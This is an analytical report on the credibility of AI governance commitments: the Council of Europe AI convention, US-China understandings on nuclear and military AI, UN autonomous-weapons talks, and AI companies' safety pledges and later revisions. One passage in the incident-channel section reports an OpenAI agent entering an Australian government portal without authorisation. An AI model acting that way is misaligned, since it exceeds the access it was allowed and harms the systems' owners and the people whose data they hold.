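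The convention allows only one reservation, which lets a federal country adjust its duties to the division of power between its central and regional governments. The United States could use it, since American states pass many of their own AI laws, but the federal government would still have to comply.

The ban on other reservations looks strict until one reads Article 3, which contains exemptions that many governments might otherwise have asked for:

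- A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions.
- The convention does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- National defence is outside the convention entirely.

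Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's exclusion of national security a "blanket exemption". Under the explanatory report, the exemption is narrower, and the convention normally still covers ordinary police work and systems with both civilian and security uses when their purpose is civilian. But each government in effect decides what its security interests are, and no court or committee under the convention can overrule it. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about effective enforcement.

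A rival can infer little about any one signatory's plans from the exemption for defence, because the drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. A human rights body was never likely to produce an arms treaty, so it would be unfair to judge the convention as a failed one. But a rival would be wrong to treat a signature on it as a promise of military restraint.

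The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other companies, including a frontier AI developer selling its own models, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

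### Who has signed, and who could not

The convention was not in force in September 2026, when the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union on May 15. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more are needed. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Even if all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 1, 2027.

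Some published accounts are wrong about which states have signed or ratified the convention. According to an August 2025 update to Werner's 2024 article, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention would enter into force that November, after ratifications by Britain, France, Norway and Moldova. The list of signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no ratification by any of the four, and France has not signed in its own name. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

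Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Ratifications by Andorra, San Marino, Liechtenstein and Iceland would be enough to bring the treaty into force, but China would learn nothing from them about how the United States intends to use AI.

The United States signed the convention on September 5, 2024, under Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. It attached no declaration, so it has never said how it would treat private companies under the convention. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions,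 and Treaties* (2026), does not mention the AI convention.

That omission is weak evidence of support. The review behind the order covered treaties to which the United States was a party, and the country has only signed this one. The review is also continuing, according to the order. The Dutch database records no American renunciation, and the Council still counted the United States as a signatory in September. The signature and any interim obligation it carries therefore appear to stand, but nothing suggests that the administration is preparing to ratify.

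China and Russia were not eligible to sign the convention, so B should not read their missing signatures as refusals. The convention is open to the Council's members, the EU and eleven other states that helped to draft it, and China was not among the eleven. Russia lost its membership of the Council after invading Ukraine in 2022, and six months later it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). Once the AI convention is in force, the Council can invite other states to join, but only if every party agrees. If the United States or Ukraine ratified, it could veto an invitation to China or Russia.

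### What the EU and Ukraine declared

Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have said how they will deal with private companies. The Dutch database lists their statements as reservations, but on this point they are better described as declarations, since all three are choosing between options the treaty offers.

Norway made the broadest promise. When it signed, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to "activities of private actors", with no further limit.

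The EU chose the same option but described it more narrowly. It will apply the principles to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. The declaration does not mention developing a system, so it might not cover a company that trained a model in Europe but kept it to itself. The EU will keep the promise through its AI Act of 2024 and other existing laws, so companies face few new duties. Some of the Act's rules for large models rely on a voluntary code, and at least one developer has declined to sign part of it.

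Even so, the EU's ratification is better evidence than a signature. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The declaration also ties the EU's promise to the AI Act, a detailed law backed by fines. If the EU later weakened the Act, other parties could ask whether it was still meeting the convention, though they could not make it change course. The ratification shows that the EU was willing to promise other states what it had already decided to do at home.

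Ukraine took the other option and will use "other appropriate measures" for private companies, but it has not said what they are. National defence is exempt anyway, so Ukraine did not need this option to protect its drone makers. It may have chosen it because it had no AI law to point to when it signed. Ukraine can also change its choice later, so the declaration is weak evidence either way.

Ukraine also declared that the convention would not apply in territory under Russian occupation until it had regained full control there. The convention lets a state specify the territory it covers, so this declaration is not a reservation, though it resembles one. Under the explanatory report, a state needs only a valid reason for leaving out part of its territory. Ukraine cannot supervise AI systems where it does not govern, so the declaration is not evidence about its willingness to comply elsewhere.

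### What would bind a military rival

If A and B had both ratified the convention and it was in force, B would want to know which of A's activities the convention limited.

| What A does | How the convention treats it | What B could count on |
|---|---|---|
| Its army trains a model to choose targets | Outside the convention, as national defence | Nothing |
| Its spies use a model to break into B's networks | A can exempt this as national security | Only what other international law already requires |
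| A state laboratory trains a very large model and keeps it in-house | Exempt as research, unless testing could harm rights | Some exchange of information, "as appropriate" |
| A private company releases a powerful model | A must address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Measures of A's own choosing, possibly voluntary |
| Its police use facial recognition | Covered, unless national security is at stake | Safeguards that mostly protect people in A |

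The third row contains the only provision of much interest to a rival worried about a race to build larger models. Article 3 exempts research, but Article 25 still requires parties to share relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. A government could use this to tell others that a model had behaved dangerously in testing. But the duty applies only "as appropriate", and A could withhold anything it considered a national security matter.

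The convention would leave A's armed forces as free as before, so A could ratify it whether it planned military restraint or a rapid build-up. A's ratification should therefore barely change B's estimate of A's military plans. B would learn more about civilian AI from American ratification, because the United States would have to declare whether it meant to apply the convention's principles to its private developers or rely on other measures.

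## What the United States and China have promised each other on AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence, and China was never eligible to sign it. The United States and China have instead made looser political commitments to each other on AI, which came out of presidential meetings in November 2024, September 2026 and November 2026. The two governments described these commitments in separate statements that do not always match, so each first has to work out what the other thinks it promised.

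### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary made the same point, according to Reuters. The two governments issued no joint text, but their matching accounts serve nearly the same purpose, since neither government can easily disown its own account.

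The United States gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Its 2022 nuclear policy review had already committed it to keeping a human "in the loop", and Congress put a similar policy into the annual defence act in December 2024. The promise gave Washington more information about China, which American officials had been urging to make such a statement since at least May 2024. But China probably gave up little either, because a leader who lets software launch nuclear weapons loses personal control of them. Each side has good reason to keep the promise even if the other breaks it, so it is the most dependable of the three. For the same reason, a rival should have expected the same conduct without it.

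Outsiders could hardly detect a breach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act. The Western public learned of the system only in 1993. If software had replaced those officers, satellite photographs would not have shown the change.

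The wording is also narrow, since it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that lead to it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an attack reported by an AI system is formally in control, but may have little basis for doubting the report. Two months before the Lima meeting, about 60 states at a summit in Seoul endorsed human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China did not, perhaps because it wanted to keep AI in its warning systems, or because it disliked a text that American allies had largely drafted.

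### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Biden and Xi had also agreed in 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met only once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

Donald Trump and Xi tried again to agree on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published its account in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's State Council published its own a few hours later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. They match almost line for line, so officials had evidently negotiated the wording, but they differ in four places.

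| Point | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese passage uses "AI". Although the name itself matters little, the difference shows that an American report of what both leaders agreed may go further than anything China has itself endorsed.

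The difference in dates could have mattered more if the two sides had met in October, which would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one. By early December both deadlines had passed, and neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the dialogue. They may have met quietly, since China's commerce ministry disclosed the first exchange, in September, only after officials had held it on the margins of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. But on November 19 Xi was still saying that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI risks, which suggests that any talks were not going well.

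There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working. The two statements do not define an incident or say who would answer a call. China's foreign ministry added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

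China's record gives some reason to doubt that it would answer a call during an AI incident. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing has withheld contact when relations were bad, and an AI incident is likely to make them bad. The caller would know at once that nobody was answering, but could do little except complain.

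The channel could still be useful because neither country wants a war that starts with a software accident. Even messages that are nonbinding and easy to fake can be informative when both sides want the same outcome. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose state B finds an AI agent from state A inside the controls of its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If A would deny intent after 95% of accidents and 90% of attacks, its denial should raise B's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 51%. If A also shuts the agent down within an hour and hands over its activity logs, which it would do after 90% of accidents but only 30% of attacks, B's estimate should rise to 76%. The channel would therefore be most useful if the two governments had agreed beforehand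 on what evidence to send through it.

A government can also report only what it knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an American company took three months to report a similar breach in China, the official channel would not help in the meantime.

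### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. He described the understanding in three ways:

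- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version is far broader than the third, and an army could comply with one while breaking the other.

| Use of AI | A human in every military decision | A human in the launch of every major operation |
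|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Breach | No breach |
| A commander launches drones, which then choose their own targets | Breach | No breach |
| Software plans a large attack and a general approves it after a minute's reading | No breach | No breach |
| An AI agent shuts down a rival's power grid without orders | Breach | Breach, if a cyberattack counts as a major operation |

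Both navies have had automatic guns of this kind for decades, so on the broadest reading both countries were in breach as soon as they made the promise. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, and Trump and Xi much more likely had the narrow reading in mind, if they discussed the details at all.

China has not confirmed even that much in its published account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's view and did not mention military operations or an agreement on them. The same report did list an agreed action plan for the wider relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements. The two governments do not appear to have issued a joint text on military AI, although on the same trip Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin put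 their names to one on nuclear risks. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

China's silence could mean that Xi merely nodded at a remark by Trump and Bessent took the nod as agreement, or that Chinese officials preferred to keep a real agreement vague. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could easily publish a sentence or two confirming any agreement. If they do not, other governments should give Bessent's account less weight.

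It is also unclear which officials would carry out the understanding. Bessent runs the Treasury and has no authority over the armed forces, and the September exchange on AI took place within the trade talks. The Pentagon's rules would be better evidence of what Washington accepted. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out weapons that choose targets without human approval. Washington would have to rewrite that rule if it had accepted the broad version of the understanding, while the narrow version would require no changes.

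The narrow version is easy to believe but of little use to a rival, because neither president is likely to let a machine start a major operation anyway. The broad version would be valuable, but it is hard to believe because drones that wait for a person to approve each strike will lose to faster drones that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that Xi accepted the broad version, and that accepting it would raise the chance of Chinese compliance from 20% to 30%. Bessent's report should then raise the American estimate of compliance only from 20% to 25%, which is too small a change for generals to plan around.

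A breach would be hard to detect in peacetime because a software update can allow a remotely controlled drone to choose its own targets. War would produce some evidence, since a drone that keeps tracking a moving target after jamming has cut its radio link is probably steering itself. By then, however, the other side would be more concerned about the war than about the broken understanding.

### Chips and competition in the same week

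Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting time on them in overseas data centres. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on November 19, the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

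Unlike the understanding, the rule has a published text and an agency to enforce it, and a wilful violation can carry up to twenty years in prison under American export law. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The rule will also take business from American chip makers and the data centres that buy from them. China can infer that the United States will accept commercial losses to stay ahead in AI, but it has seen no comparable American sacrifice to keep humans in military decisions.

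Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Rivals have kept an agreement separate from their competition before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, with rules to help their warships avoid collisions and mock attacks, and it held up well through years of naval rivalry. But that agreement listed the dangerous manoeuvres, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. The Shenzhen understanding has no such list, and no one has announced any meetings under it.

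Trump also ruled out anything more ambitious. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi's words sound more cooperative, but American officials have an obvious reason to discount them. China is behind and short of chips, so it would gain if the United States slowed down, whether or not China meant to do the same.

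The suspicion is mutual. Earlier in the autumn, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter control of the most advanced AI, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. When each side assumes that the other's talk of safety is a trick, words alone won't show that a proposal is sincere.

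### Declarations on military AI

The United States and China have also had the chance to join wider texts on military AI. The most detailed is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Endorsing states promise to review new weapons for legality, test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that clause in November 2023 while it sought more endorsements.

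The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI, and each summit has produced a declaration.

| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
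| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

China endorsed the vaguest text and stayed out of the others. It may have been willing to talk about responsible use but not to accept specifics. It may also have been unwilling to join an American project regardless of the text, though that would explain its position on the Political Declaration better than its position at the Seoul summit. The American position changed between Seoul and A Coruña because Trump had replaced Biden. Other governments do not seem to have penalized the United States for this. The change should also lower a rival's confidence in the earlier American endorsements, which evidently lasted only as long as the administration that made them.

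At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remained unrestricted. This describes autonomous drones well, but it fits weapons testing less well because an army that fields unreliable systems endangers its own soldiers. For that reason, states would probably keep most of the Political Declaration's promises on testing and training whether or not they had endorsed it.

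A government that broke any of these commitments would face some embarrassment with its allies. China gave nothing in return for the Political Declaration, so it could not claim that an American breach had wronged it. Outsiders would also struggle to detect most breaches. They can read a defence ministry's published policy but cannot tell whether a classified targeting system went through the tests that the policy requires.

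### Rules on autonomous weapons at the UN

On November 21, 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. Experts now have two years to draft a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

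The American position is hard to reconcile with a generous reading of Shenzhen. If Washington had really accepted that humans must take part in every military decision, a binding rule would have constrained it little and would have held China to the same standard. A government might oppose a binding rule it meant to follow because it feared that rivals would cheat undetected, but that fear applies just as much to the understanding Bessent described.

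Since 2018, China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons narrowly. In a paper it submitted that year, a weapon counted as fully autonomous only if it had several features at once, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it could learn to exceed its makers' expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and keep every system it was likely to build.

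The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each block a text. In 1995 the members did agree to ban one weapon before armies had used it widely, lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States cancelled one laser programme that year, and China, which had been offering a blinding laser for export, later stopped making it. Both countries eventually consented to be bound by the ban. However, blinding lasers were a minor weapon that armies could do without, whereas armies expect to need AI to win a war.

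If the experts agree on a binding text, each state will still have to decide whether to sign and ratify it, and with what reservations. A non-binding text could be ready sooner. Either would at least have to define human involvement. A rival could then compare a state's weapons and military manuals with an agreed standard, which is not possible with three versions of a sentence from a television interview.

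## What AI companies have signed, and what they did next

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would restrain the private companies training the most capable models. Those companies have signed their own safety promises since 2023. A company has no legislature to ratify what it signs, so a rival has to look for something else that would deter the company from breaking its promise.

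### What takes the place of ratification

The simplest substitute is a safety policy adopted by the company's board. It gives staff a rule to point to, but the board can change it at its next meeting. A contract is firmer because the other party can enforce it. If a company's contract with an outside tester guarantees access to its models, the tester can sue when the company shuts it out. A competitor or foreign government cannot, because it is not a party to the contract.

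Regulators can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, settled with it in 2012, and fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. An AI company that advertised safety tests it had not run might face a similar case. The FTC would have more trouble acting against a company that openly dropped its promise to run the tests before it skipped them.

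Regulators can also demand promises in return for something a company needs. OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it reorganised in October 2025. Delaware's conditions included keeping a safety committee that can halt a model's release, so the committee's power no longer depends only on OpenAI's goodwill.

| What gives the promise force | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out |
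|---|---|---|
| Board-adopted policy | The board | The board adopts a new version |
| Contract | The other party | Renegotiation or expiry |
| Regulator's existing powers | The regulator | Often by dropping the promise openly before breaking it |
| Statute | A public authority, sometimes a court | By whatever changes the statute allows |

A statute comes closest to ratification, but until 2025 almost every promise on the safety of advanced models was of the kind in the first row of the table.

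### Scoring the White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous flaws before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, label AI-made content, publish reports on what their models could do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease.

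*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, grades all sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

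The low scores don't prove that the companies broke their word. A company that protects its weights well has good reason to keep the details private, and the study could credit only what companies disclosed. Some of the sixteen, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were also not competing to build the most powerful general models, and most of the 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. For a rival, however, an undisclosed safeguard is little better than none. If company A cannot see how company B protects its weights, B's promise gives A no new reason to spend more on protecting its own.

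High scores also need careful reading, because a company can earn them by publishing a great deal. OpenAI's first place is little evidence of whether it kept a separate promise made the same month. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near that share. OpenAI had set no schedule for the pledge, and no outsider had access to its computing records.

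### Seoul and the Gemini 2.5 dispute

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more precise. The sixteen companies that signed had to produce safety frameworks, or plans for managing severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

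Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve signatories that had published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Mistral and Zhipu were not on METR's list.

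One of the twelve was only an eight-page draft, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published on the day the summit opened. xAI said a final version would follow within three months, but it missed that deadline as well and published it in August 2025. It faced no formal penalty for the delay because the Seoul text provided none.

Publishing a framework is also easy, so a better test of a company's commitment is what it does when the framework conflicts with a product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within days. It published a short document on the model's safety on April 16 and more detail later that month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

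Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It had called the March release "experimental" and said that full documentation would come once the model was generally available. In the Seoul text, companies had promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks and about the role of outside testers, but the text set no deadline and allowed them to withhold sensitive information. That wording favoured Google, but the critics had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, since millions of people could already use the model.

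The letter had no legal effect, but it showed rivals how a signatory was likely to read an unclear clause. Rivals can expect signatories to use the label "experimental" to postpone the paperwork, and may be tempted to do the same.

### Three answers to the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the mandatory duties the AI Act has imposed on them since August 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who must write a risk framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before selling it, and report serious incidents.

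| Answer | Companies (August 2025) | What the company still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others | The Act's duties, met by following the code |
| Signed one chapter | xAI (safety and security) | The Act's duties on transparency and copyright, met in some other way |
| Refused | Meta | All the Act's duties, met in some other way |

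Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI supported the safety chapter but said that other parts would harm innovation. Unlike a treaty reservation, its partial signature did not reduce its legal duties, since the Act's copyright rules bind xAI exactly as they bind Google.

Signing the code therefore mostly affects how a company shows that it complies with the law. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that haven't signed should expect more questions about how they comply. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them only since August 2026.

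A rival can learn more from a company's signature on the European code than from its signature on the Seoul commitments, because a regulator will compare the company's conduct with the code. A refusal is harder to interpret. Meta may have planned to do less on safety, or it may have objected mainly to the copyright chapter and preferred to argue its case under the Act alone. xAI's choice is clearer because it accepted the chapter on severe risks and rejected the two that would have exposed its training data to more scrutiny.

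### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Several safety policies let a company lower its safeguards if competitors do not match them. Anthropic added such a clause to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might reduce its own requirements, because its models would then add little to total risk. If it did, it would publicly admit that the overall danger was high and press the US government to regulate.

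OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's framework of February 2025 is less explicit, but it describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little good if only Google adopted them.

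The companies have a serious case for these clauses. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, customers and engineers move to the others, and less careful people build the same dangerous models. A promise to stop regardless would also be hard to believe, since investors and staff would press the company to break it. An honest condition may be more useful to a rival than an absolute pledge that nobody expects the company to keep.

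Critics reply that a conditional promise gives the least protection during a race, when it is most needed, because some company will skimp on safety. The company that made the promise also decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Competitors rarely publish enough to confirm this either way, so an executive who wants to release a model can usually find a rival whose safeguards look weaker.

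Mistakes make this worse. Suppose two companies will each keep strict safeguards as long as each believes that the other does, and that in every generation of models each has a chance e of wrongly deciding that the other has slipped. The chance that both promises survive n generations is

(1 − e)²ⁿ

If e is 10%, that is only 35% after five generations, even though neither company ever wanted to relax. These figures are invented, and the formula treats the errors as independent. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level would limit the fall, but OpenAI could still fall to just above the level of the least careful developer.

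The condition also differs from Russia's offer on New START's limits, which gave the United States a reason to stay within them. If Anthropic lowers its safeguards because a competitor has none, the competitor loses little and may even welcome the change. Rivals can therefore learn from the clause how Anthropic may react, but it doesn't give them much reason to behave better.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI revised their policies

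In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. It kept an important part of the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter level of protection. Anthropic had not established that the model needed that level, but could no longer rule it out.

About a week before that release, however, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic considered the change minor, but when a company changes a standard days before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have met the original.

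In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause. Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that governments had not followed with their own rules, as it had once hoped they would, and that tests for dangerous abilities had proved less clear-cut than it expected.

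In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a public list of safety goals. These make its conduct easier to observe. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the openness but took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

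OpenAI's April 2025 revision was less dramatic. Besides adding the clause on rivals, OpenAI stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and moved it to its product usage rules. OpenAI said the new version focused on the gravest harms and had clearer criteria. Critics noted that its models were improving quickly in the category it had removed.

Both companies announced their main changes openly, and neither had promised to keep its policy forever. But when Anthropic narrowed its promise, competition was as intense as anyone in 2023 could have predicted, so the pressure the pledge was meant to withstand ended it. A rival would do better to treat such a policy as a forecast of how the company will act over the next model or two than as a lasting limit.

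### Four leaders call for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, the heads of four competing laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of the most advanced models. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

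The timing of the four leaders' statements weakens what a rival can infer from them. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The leaders may well have been sincere, but a company that only wanted to avoid a harsher law would also have had reason to speak then.

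Amodei made one specific promise, that Anthropic would immediately give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things it would leave out of a report, so this promise is much riskier for an insincere company than a statement about pace. How much riskier depends on what the evaluators may publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

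Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up or postponing the money from a share sale is a real cost, but caution may not be the only reason for the decision, as with Anthropic's early delay of Claude.

On pace itself, Amodei attached a condition much like the one in Anthropic's policy of 2024, this time about countries. Democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. Any more, and Chinese projects would pull ahead. He hoped eventually for agreements with such governments, and ranked them by difficulty:

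1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and spend four of those months on safety. If Chinese developers keep going, they close the gap to two months, and Amodei's condition then leaves the Americans almost no room to slow down further. China could expect American restraint to be temporary unless China also slowed down, which it would have to do while behind.

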